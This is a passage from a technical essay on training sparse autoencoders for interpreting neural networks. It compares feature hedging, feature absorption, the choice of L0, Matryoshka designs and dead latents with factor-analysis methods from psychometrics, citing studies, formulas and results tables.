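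A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here. The second feature occurs only with the first, so the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a correct one. If the second feature can also occur alone but is more common alongside the first, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent acquires a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. If they are independent, the latent learns the first feature correctly, as in factor analysis. With two latents, the SAE recovered both of the correlated features in their tests. (Setting L0 too low can also mix features, even when the dictionary is wide enough.)

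To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, then compared the result with the same SAE trained further without the new latents. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, the new latents should take over those parts, and the old decoder directions should change along the new ones. The hedging score is the size of that change minus the change along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, the score was much higher for narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was never zero. When they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, it learned to detect CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction changed most along the new one detects "rel," an attribute of web links that is used mainly to load style sheets.

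The comparison between widths probably exaggerates the trend. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The score is an average over all the old latents, and in the wide SAE most of these are unrelated to the few new ones, so the average would be lower even if each missing feature caused as much mixing as in the narrow SAE.

### Keeping too many components

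In factor analysis, an unnecessary factor makes the solution ambiguous in a way that rotation doesn't. In 1950 Olav Reiersøl studied when the data determine the loadings, and his analysis implies that a model with more factors than it needs has infinitely many solutions. For example, vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on the verbal factor and a unique variance of 0.36. Suppose we add a factor on which only vocabulary has a loading, t, and reduce the unique variance to 0.36 − t². The model then implies the same covariances for every t between 0 and 0.6. We could have done the same with any other test, so the data can't determine whether the extra factor is important or trivial, or even which test it involves.

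This ambiguity doesn't affect the verbal and speed factors, which helps explain why extra factors are fairly harmless in simulations. Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch found that keeping too many factors usually caused much less error in the loadings on the true factors than keeping too few. Fava and Velicer found that extra factors had little effect on scores for well-defined factors, but did more damage when loadings were weak or samples were small. Psychometricians therefore often advise keeping too many factors rather than too few when in doubt.

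That advice is riskier for SAEs because extra latents can also change the useful ones. The training objective rewards any rearrangement that makes the code sparser. The mildest change is feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. This division is reasonable, and a researcher who notices it can use both latents.

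Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE on the same model, a latent seems to detect tokens that begin with S but is not active on the word "short." A different latent detects "short" and its variants, and its decoder direction includes a component for beginning with S. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent is about five times as active on that word, so it adds roughly as much of the beginning-with-S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the main latent most strongly would miss the exception.

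They also prove that sparsity rewards this. Let f₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and f₂ the direction for "short," which occurs only with f₁. Both have length one and are perpendicular. For any δ between 0 and 1, give the two latents these directions:

- The S latent has the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and the decoder direction f₁.
- The "short" latent has the encoder direction f₂ and the decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

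On "short," the S latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the other latent an activation of 1. The decoder outputs (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ, so reconstruction is always perfect. But the activations add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is smallest at δ = 1, when the S latent is completely inactive on "short." If f₁ is present on 25% of inputs and f₂ on 5%, full absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 without making reconstruction less accurate. The proof does not require decoder columns to have length one, as is usual, but with that constraint the total activation on "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41.

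Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar absorption rate, 0.49, in the first-letter task for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. In that SAE, the information about each first letter was spread over three latents on average.

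Extra latents can also go to a single feature that varies continuously. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a shorter arc. A similar problem occurs in factor analysis when test items are scored right or wrong. Easy and hard items can form separate factors even though they all measure the same ability, because the probability of a right answer doesn't rise linearly with ability. In both cases, the number of components depends on how well a linear model can approximate a curve.

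Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, and absorption gets worse as it gets wider. A trainer can't avoid both by choosing a width in between, because a single SAE can have both errors. It may be too narrow to represent thousands of rare features and still have latents for common words that absorb the "begins with S" feature.

### Reporting several levels at once

Personality psychologists had a similar long dispute over the number of factors. Cattell's questionnaire measured 16. Hans Eysenck argued for three: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a mixture of hostility and impulsiveness). Paul Costa and Robert McCrae defended five: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Eysenck titled a 1991 paper on the subject "Dimensions of personality: 16, 5, or 3?"

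Many psychologists now treat these as descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail. Cattell's 16 factors correlate with one another, and analyzing those correlations gives about five broader factors. In 2006 Lewis Goldberg described a way to construct a series of solutions from the top down. The analyst extracts one factor, then two, then three, rotating each solution separately, and computes everyone's factor scores at each level. Correlations between the scores at neighboring levels show which broad factors divide into which narrower ones. The analyst stops when a solution includes a factor on which no variable has its highest loading.

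Kristian Markon, Robert Krueger and David Watson published a hierarchy in 2005 that shows how such levels can fit together. With three factors, they found negative emotionality, positive emotionality and disinhibition. With four, disinhibition split into disagreeableness and a lack of conscientiousness. With five, positive emotionality split into extraversion and openness. Eysenck's psychoticism resembles the undivided disinhibition factor, so the three-factor and five-factor models need not contradict each other.

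Bussmann and colleagues trained a similar series of separate SAEs, with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, on a small language model trained on children's stories. They then linked latents with similar activations in SAEs of adjacent sizes. The SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she," "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily" or "Sue," because each name had its own latent.

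A Matryoshka SAE, which gets its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts the levels into one dictionary. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents. Training also required the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the sum runs over the five sizes, and L_aux is the usual extra term for dead latents, weighted by α. If an early latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily," the smaller reconstructions would get worse, because they can't use the later latent for "Lily." This removes most of the reward for absorption.

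The closest classical model to a Matryoshka SAE is the bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford proposed in 1937, before Goldberg's series. In a bifactor model, every test loads on a general factor and may also load on a narrower one. Similarly, a Matryoshka SAE keeps the general latent when it adds specific ones, so "Lily" can activate both. In Goldberg's series, by contrast, the five factors replace the three.

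At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same width.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well than the ordinary SAE and took about 50% longer to train. When the reconstructions replaced Gemma's activations, the model's predictions were about as good with either SAE, at least at higher values of L0. The Matryoshka SAE's latents were also less composite. With 36,864 latents in each SAE, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for the ordinary SAE. As the width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed the same on almost all the practical tests, while other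 designs often got worse.

Two benchmarks support the main result. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, and their advantage grew with width. On *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known true features, Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best of the five designs tested, although they explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the features poorly, so a trainer who chose between these designs by explained variance would have picked the wrong one.

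The main drawback is hedging. The first 2,048 latents work as a narrow SAE, so they tend to mix in parts of features that only later latents represent. Chanin and colleagues point out in their hedging study that absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds it. They therefore gave each level's loss its own weight. In a toy example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the two effects cancel almost exactly. When the specific features occurred at different rates, no single weight worked for all three.

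On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five nested levels and gave each one a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger level. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than either equal weights or no nesting on several measures, including concept detection and feature splitting. SAEs with heavier inner levels did better on one test of how well an SAE separates concepts but not on another test of the same ability, and the researchers could not explain the difference. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same general features.

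Whoever trains a Matryoshka SAE still has to choose the widths. Goldberg's series ends when the next factor has no variables of its own, but the outermost dictionary has no comparable limit. The number of inner levels seems to matter less. With three levels instead of five, Bussmann and colleagues got better predictions from the language model but more absorption. With ten, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the predictions were much worse and the latents harder to interpret.

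## Is there a correct level of sparsity?

After choosing a width, a trainer still has to choose L0. Trainers usually run SAEs at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), for example, describes such curves as a Pareto front (the best available compromises between sparsity and error) and suggests using them to compare designs. No point on the curve is more correct than another, so any L0 low enough to give a readable code seems acceptable.

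Some researchers pick a round number for the target L0. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained SAEs on networks that control robot arms. They tried several penalty weights and generally kept the one whose average L0 was nearest 50. On one network, in four of the six places where they tried this rule, the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than always predicting their average would have. They chose other weights there, and at one layer they ended up with 66 active latents in one part of the network and 125 in another. The procedure would not have revealed the problem if 50 had been only somewhat too low.

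Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, had better evidence because they could compare latents with known film genres. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on a network that recommends films, then measured how strongly each genre correlated with its best latent. The average correlation was highest at an L1 weight of 0.1, where L0 was 102 and the SAE explained 96% of the variance. Halving the weight raised L0 to 137 and made reconstruction almost perfect, while doubling it lowered L0 to 29 and the explained variance to 85%. The reconstruction figures alone would not have shown that the middle setting matched the genres best.

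Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so anyone training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations needs to know whether a correct L0 exists and, if so, how to find it without labels.

### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. If a network represents 200 features on an average token, an SAE with 50 active latents cannot give each feature its own latent. They tested the consequences on artificial data, where they knew the true L0 (the average number of features present).

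Their smallest case has five features with perpendicular directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for the four features each picked up a component of the fifth, but not of one another. This component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

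The negative components may matter more in practice, because most pairs of features in language seldom occur together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. Someone who amplified that latent to get French poetry from the model would also needlessly push its activations away from Harry Potter.

Their larger case has 50 features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and those for the most common features were the worst.

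The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true directions and also limited to five active latents. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than the correct one. A researcher who chose between them using a plot of reconstruction against L0 would therefore discard the correct dictionary. The plot is still a fair test of compression, but below the true L0 it is a misleading test of whether the latents match features.

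### Why the loss rewards the mistake

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each has strength 1 when present, and only one latent may be active. On inputs that contain both features, a correct latent for the first reconstructs f₁ but misses f₂, for a squared error of 1. On inputs that contain only the first feature, its error is 0.

Now tilt this latent slightly, by adding ε (epsilon) times f₂ to its direction and rescaling it to length one. If the encoder uses the same direction, the two errors become

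first feature alone: ε² / (1 + ε²)

both features: (1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 0.1, the error on inputs with both features falls from 1 to 0.80, while the error on the first feature alone rises from 0 to only 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the first error falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.0001. The increase shrinks with the square of the tilt, while the decrease shrinks only in proportion to it, so some small tilt lowers the average error however rarely the two features occur together. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the correct latent even if it starts there.

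Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features, provided that some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents. The best tilt can be large. If f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with f₂ on another 40%, the correct latents have an average error of 0.40, while tilting the first latent by 34 degrees reduces it to 0.15. In this example, an SAE with one latent for f₁ and another halfway between f₁ and f₂ reconstructs every input perfectly, but neither latent represents f₂ by itself.

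This is closely related to the feature hedging of narrow SAEs. Here the dictionary has room for every feature, but the sparsity level allows too few latents to be active at once.

The proof implies that any two features that sometimes occur together will mix, always with a positive sign, but in the five-feature tests, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder's constant vector, which can supply the average amount of any feature that the SAE misses. Mixing the missing feature into a latent then helps only if it corrects that average. The latent should add some of the missing feature if its own feature tends to occur with it, and subtract some if the two tend not to occur together.

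### Estimating L0 from the decoder

If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions will overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average overlap between decoder directions:

c = (2 / (M(M − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, M is the width, and the sum runs over every pair of latents. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular directions of length one each contain 0.3 of a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap.

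They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. As L0 fell, c changed little at first and then rose sharply. The elbow just before the rise was at an L0 of about 200 on both models. As a separate check, they used sparse probing to test how well a few latents can detect a given concept, on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at about the same L0. On Llama, c also had a clear minimum, as in the artificial data, but on layer 5 of Gemma its lowest value was somewhere in a long, shallow stretch above the elbow.

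Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is between 200 and 250. That estimate does not carry over directly to other models, but it suggests that many published latents are mixtures.

The best L0 also depends on the width. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, they expected it to learn the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are present on average. Both c and the mixing were lowest near an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11, although some hedging remained. Comparing widths at a fixed L0, as Leask and colleagues did at about 40, may therefore put wider SAEs at a disadvantage. If the best L0 also rises with width in real models, an L0 of 40 may have been too low for their wider SAEs, which could explain some of the faults of wide dictionaries.

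The exact penalty weight may matter less with JumpReLU. In the 50-feature model, a wide range of weights all gave an L0 near 11. This may be because features in this model are either clearly present or absent, so any weight that puts the cutoff between the noise and the typical feature activates the same latents. Features of a real language model may vary more smoothly in strength, which would make the result more sensitive to the weight. On Gemma, c was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. JumpReLU SAEs were also much better at sparse probing when L0 was high.

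### Limits of a single number

Finding the elbow on real models takes judgment, as it does in Cattell's scree test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their measure is better at ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, than at finding the exact optimum. They recommend combining it with tests such as sparse probing when labels are available. The measure is most useful when there are no labels, as with networks trained on biological or chemical data.

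It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training an SAE at each of many values of L0 and, if the best L0 depends on width, repeating this for each width. The researchers devised a method that adjusts L0 during training to minimize c. It worked very well on artificial data but required a lot of tuning on language models.

Different latents may also need different cutoffs, but BatchTopK applies the same one to all of them. The researchers looked for mixing on Gemma by measuring how strongly each decoder direction overlapped with ordinary activation vectors. A latent that represents one rare feature should have almost no overlap with most of them. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the overlaps were widely spread, which suggests mixing. At 750, most overlaps were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of very large overlaps appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 was too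 high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it works better at high L0.

The measure also assumes that the true features are single directions and nearly perpendicular. If a language model stores related features in similar directions, as it may with Einstein and scientists, the directions in the correct dictionary overlap. Choosing the L0 with the least overlap might then separate those features too much.

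In more realistic artificial data, no L0 gives correct latents. For *SynthSAEBench*, the same two researchers placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features and an average of 34 present at a time. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and values of L0 from 15 to 45, then scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). A perfect detector scores 1, and the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the data contained enough information for more accurate detection.

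Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so the best setting depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Someone monitoring a model for rare, dangerous behavior may prefer false alarms, while someone describing what a latent means may prefer misses. For later experiments, the researchers chose an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs. This is below the true value of 34, as one might expect for a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as there are features.

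### Complexity settings in factor rotation

Rotation criteria in factor analysis also contain a choice about how much complexity to allow. In 1970 Charles Crawford and George Ferguson put several criteria into one family, which minimizes

(1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ₖ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ₗ λᵢⱼ²λₗⱼ²

where λᵢⱼ is the loading of test i on factor j. The first sum is large when tests load on several factors, and the second when factors load on several tests. The analyst chooses κ (kappa), between 0 and 1. At κ = 0, a factor may load on every test without penalty, so the solution can include a broad general factor. A higher κ spreads the variance more evenly among the factors.

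With orthogonal rotation, particular values of κ give methods psychometricians already used. For 24 tests and four factors, κ is 0 for quartimax, 0.042 for varimax, 0.083 for equamax and 0.115 for parsimax. *SIMPCA* (2019), which rotates principal components instead of factors, proves that κ makes no difference when all the columns have the same length.

The choice among these methods often matters little in practice. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues scored the sparseness of the loadings from 0 to 1 in five data sets. In four of them, the methods' scores differed by less than 0.01. In the fifth, on Boston housing, quartimax scored 0.31 and the other three methods scored 0.39.

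A better value of the criterion does not guarantee a simpler solution. In simulations, *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) found that quartimax gave more interpretable loadings than the more popular varimax. It also found that some other stationary points of the varimax criterion had simpler loadings than the best varimax solution.

Geomin, an oblique method that Allen Yates introduced in 1987, penalizes complex tests less. For each test, it takes the geometric mean of the squared loadings, after adding a small constant to each, and minimizes the sum of these means. One loading near zero makes a test's mean small, so the test can load on several other factors without adding much to the sum.

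Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, use a family of criteria that more closely resembles the penalties in SAEs. They minimize

Σᵢ Σⱼ |λᵢⱼ|ᵖ

for some p above 0 and at most 1. With p = 1, this is the L1 norm of the loadings. Loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 then cost the same as loadings of 1 and 0. With p = 0.5, the first pair costs 1.41 and the second costs 1, so the criterion favors exact zeros. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches a count of the nonzero loadings, much as JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents. Smaller values of p also create more local optima, so Liu and colleagues recommend starting with p = 1.

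They prove that the rotation recovers the true loadings as the sample grows, but only if the true loadings minimize the criterion. They then simulated 18 tests that each load on two of three factors, with loadings chosen so that this condition holds for p = 0.5 but fails for p = 1. With 3,000 people, the rotation correctly identified 97% of the true zeros for p = 0.5 but only 73% for p = 1. An SAE whose L0 is too low fails the equivalent condition because the correct dictionary does not have the lowest error, so more training data will not correct the problem.

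A factor analyst who chooses a poor rotation criterion can rotate the same factors again without changing the fit. In an SAE, L0 affects both the fit and the directions, so changing it properly requires further training.

### Scoring fit and sparseness together

In October 2026, Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues proposed an Interpretability Index that combines the two goals in one number:

I = √(E × G)

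E is the share of the tests' variance that the factors explain. G is the average sparseness of the factors, weighted by how much variance each explains. For one factor and J tests, the sparseness is

g = (J^¼ − ‖λ‖₂/‖λ‖₄) / (J^¼ − 1)

where ‖λ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared loadings, and ‖λ‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A factor with equal loadings on every test scores 0, and a factor with a loading on only one test scores 1. The index is a geometric mean, so a high score on one part cannot make up for a score near zero on the other.

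Rotation does not change how much variance the factors explain, so it changes the index only through sparseness. For the Holzinger–Swineford tests, the index is 0.326 before rotation, 0.440 with varimax, and 0.489 with infomax, the highest of the ten methods. The five highest-scoring methods all allow correlated factors. Their scores are close, so the researchers choose among them using their numerical version of Thurstone's rules. Geomin does best on this test, with a failure rate of 3%, compared with 7% for infomax.

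The infomax solution has a sparseness of 0.52. If each of the four factors had equal loadings on its own six tests and none elsewhere, the sparseness would be 0.53. That is about as simple as a structure with 24 tests and four factors normally gets, so the main way to raise sparseness further is to use more factors with fewer tests each. At the extreme, a model with one factor per test and correlations among all the factors would have a sparseness close to 1, but it would only restate the correlations that the analyst wanted to explain.

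Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues also choose the number of factors by looking, in effect, for an elbow in the index rather than its maximum. In their data on the chemistry of wines, a fourth factor raised the index slightly, but they kept three because the gain was so small.

A similar index for SAEs that combined explained variance with sparsity would have the same flaw as the usual plot. In the 50-feature model with an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary explains more variance than the correct one at the same sparsity, so it would score higher.

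### Too much sparsity and too little

Rotation chooses the sparsest solution among those that fit equally well. Penalized estimation accepts a worse fit in return for sparser loadings. Hirose and Yamamoto argue for it in *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012). They use simulated data on 50 people to show that sampling error prevents the estimated loadings from having a perfect simple structure, even if the true loadings have one, and that no rotation can create it.

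Liu and colleagues prove that penalized estimation approaches rotation as the penalty's weight shrinks to zero, so both methods can be placed on a single scale of penalty weight. They tested the methods on simulated data with 15 tests and three factors. The table gives each method's average squared error in the loadings and the share of truly nonzero loadings it detected.

| Penalty weight | Error, 400 people | Error, 1,600 people | Loadings detected, 400 people |
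|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rotation only) | 0.010 | 0.003 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.1% |

A small penalty improved accuracy slightly, but a large one reduced it severely, and quadrupling the sample recovered almost none of the loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that with a reasonably large sample, searching for the best penalty weight may not be worth the effort, since rotation alone is nearly as accurate.

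An SAE trainer cannot remove the sparsity penalty entirely, because a wide dictionary can reconstruct the same activation in countless ways, whereas rotation with few factors and many tests has a limited set of solutions. At the smallest penalty Klenitskiy and colleagues tried, 0.001, an average of 822 latents were active on vectors with only 64 entries. Reconstruction was essentially perfect, but a code with more active latents than the vector has entries does little to explain the vector.

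Within the range of L0 that trainers consider, though, the same asymmetry appears. In the 50-feature model, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many intact. This is because the wrong dictionary has a lower error than the correct one when L0 is too low. When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary reconstructs as well as any other, so training may not find it, but the loss does not push training away from it.

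Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by changing L0 during training. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. One whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, even though its final L0 was correct. A trainer who is unsure of the correct L0 should therefore start with a high value and lower it during training.

This resembles the psychometricians' advice to keep too many factors rather than too few. That advice is risky for an SAE's width because of absorption, but it applies better to L0. Sparser SAEs have more absorption, so raising L0 from a very low value should reduce both absorption and the mixing of correlated features. However, the evidence that it is safer to set L0 too high than too low comes mainly from artificial data, and the latents on Gemma also seemed badly mixed at an L0 of 2,000.

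A low L0 is attractive mainly because people have fewer latents to read for each token. But they can get much of that benefit after training by reading only the strongest latents of an SAE with a higher L0.

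## What does a dead latent say about dictionary size?

Training a very wide SAE often produces latents that never activate, much as keeping too many factors in a factor analysis often produces one that hardly any test loads on. Some people who train these SAEs conclude that the dictionary is too wide. Ahmed and colleagues tried expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 for the SAEs on their brain-scan networks, and the widest had a much larger share of dead latents. They took this as a sign of over-parameterization, which helped them settle on 16.

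If dead latents indicate how many features there are, they can serve as the stopping rule for width that SAEs otherwise lack. But they may instead be a training failure, in which case they are not evidence of the number of features.

### Counting dead latents

How many latents count as dead depends on how many inputs the trainer checks. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* uses 1 million artificial samples. If tokens were independent, a latent active on one token in a million, on average, would appear dead in 37% of 1-million-token samples, but in only about one in 20,000 samples of 10 million tokens. In real text, it would be more likely to appear dead, because a rare subject tends to be concentrated in a few documents.

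Width affects the number of dead latents even when nothing has gone wrong. With an L0 of 32 and 16 million latents, the average latent is active on two tokens in a million, or 20 times in a window of 10 million. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of these rates roughly follow a bell curve, so most latents are active less often than the average. Widening the dictionary at the same L0 lowers the typical rate, so more latents fall below any fixed cutoff, even if each matches a real feature.

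A stricter definition of "active" can greatly increase the number of latents that count as inactive. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active per token, on a one-layer language model. If all latents were active equally often, each would be active on 12.5% of tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, only 0.7% of the latents were dead, meaning never active. But 75.4% were active on fewer than 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the equal share. A version with an extra penalty on large activations had almost no latents below a tenth of the equal share, but 18.4% below half of it. Baker and Li therefore accept a difference between two SAEs only if it has the same direction at both thresholds.

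A cutoff of 1.25% is far too high for most purposes. In the SAE on Qwen3.5-9B described earlier, each latent would be active on only 0.2% of tokens if all were used equally, and a latent for a rare word should be active rarely. The other quarter of Baker and Li's latents is more revealing. The rarely used latents can fill at most 19 of the 256 places on an average token, so the remaining 500 or so must each be active, on average, on nearly half of all tokens. The activation vectors have about as many entries (512), so these latents look more like a new set of axes for the same space than a sparse code, which suggests that L0 was too high. Gao and colleagues saw similar solutions on GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, starting at an L0 of about 256.

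More recently, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a billion tokens of activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They also counted the latents that were active fewer than 100 times in a test sample of 1.31 million tokens.

| L0 | Never active | Active fewer than 100 times |
|---|---|---|
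| 64 | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 78.6% |

At an L0 of 64, moving the cutoff for calling a latent dead multiplies the number of dead latents by 16. At an L0 of 256, most latents are dead under either cutoff.

### Why latents die

When a latent is inactive on a token, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives its encoder weights no gradient on that token. A latent that is inactive on every token gets no training signal and can recover only if other parts of the SAE change. In a TopK SAE, a latent can be inactive on every token because the encoder's value for it is always negative, or because the value is positive but never among the k largest.

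Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that many latents are dead before training begins. With identical settings, their SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The reason is the average activation vector, μ. At the start of training, the encoder's value for a latent with encoder direction w is

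w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. In some models, a few entries of the activation vector are always large, so the first term outweighs the second. A latent that points away from μ is then never active, and one that points strongly toward μ is always active.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ (gamma), the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that, over 100,000 inputs, the share of latents whose values are always negative should be

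Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. This is almost zero when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 15, which is roughly its value for AlphaFold3. It can't exceed 50%, but competition kills most of the other latents. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the total approaches 99.2% as γ grows, because the same 64 latents win on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for deaths from negative values and 0.89 for deaths from competition.

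Subtracting μ from the activations before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, another protein model. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how many features there are or how often each one occurs, so the original counts of dead latents can't have been evidence about either.

Simon and colleagues note that a large learning rate or strong sparsity penalty can also kill latents later, even in an SAE that starts with none dead. For example, one oversized update might push a latent's value below zero on every input.

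### How trainers revive them

Resampling, the oldest of the three standard remedies, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Tied initialization is meant to prevent dead latents by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so the latent responds to the same direction it writes.

The auxiliary loss makes dead latents reconstruct the residual, e = x − x̂. Those with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, produce a reconstruction ê, and the full loss becomes

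L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. According to Gao and colleagues, this adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

In 2024, these remedies seemed to have nearly solved the problem. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE were alive, so about 65% were dead. In their own SAE with 16 million latents, which used tied initialization and the auxiliary loss, 7% were dead. This comparison is not controlled, because the two SAEs were trained on different language models, but in tests on GPT-2 Small, most of the improvement was also attributed to these two remedies.

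They don't always work. Lim and colleagues used both and still had 69.3% dead latents at an L0 of 256. The auxiliary loss applies ReLU first, so it can't revive a latent whose value before the ReLU is always negative. On one layer of ESM3, Simon and colleagues ended training with about 75% dead latents without the auxiliary loss, about 25% with it, and almost none when they subtracted the mean instead.

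### Is the dictionary too wide?

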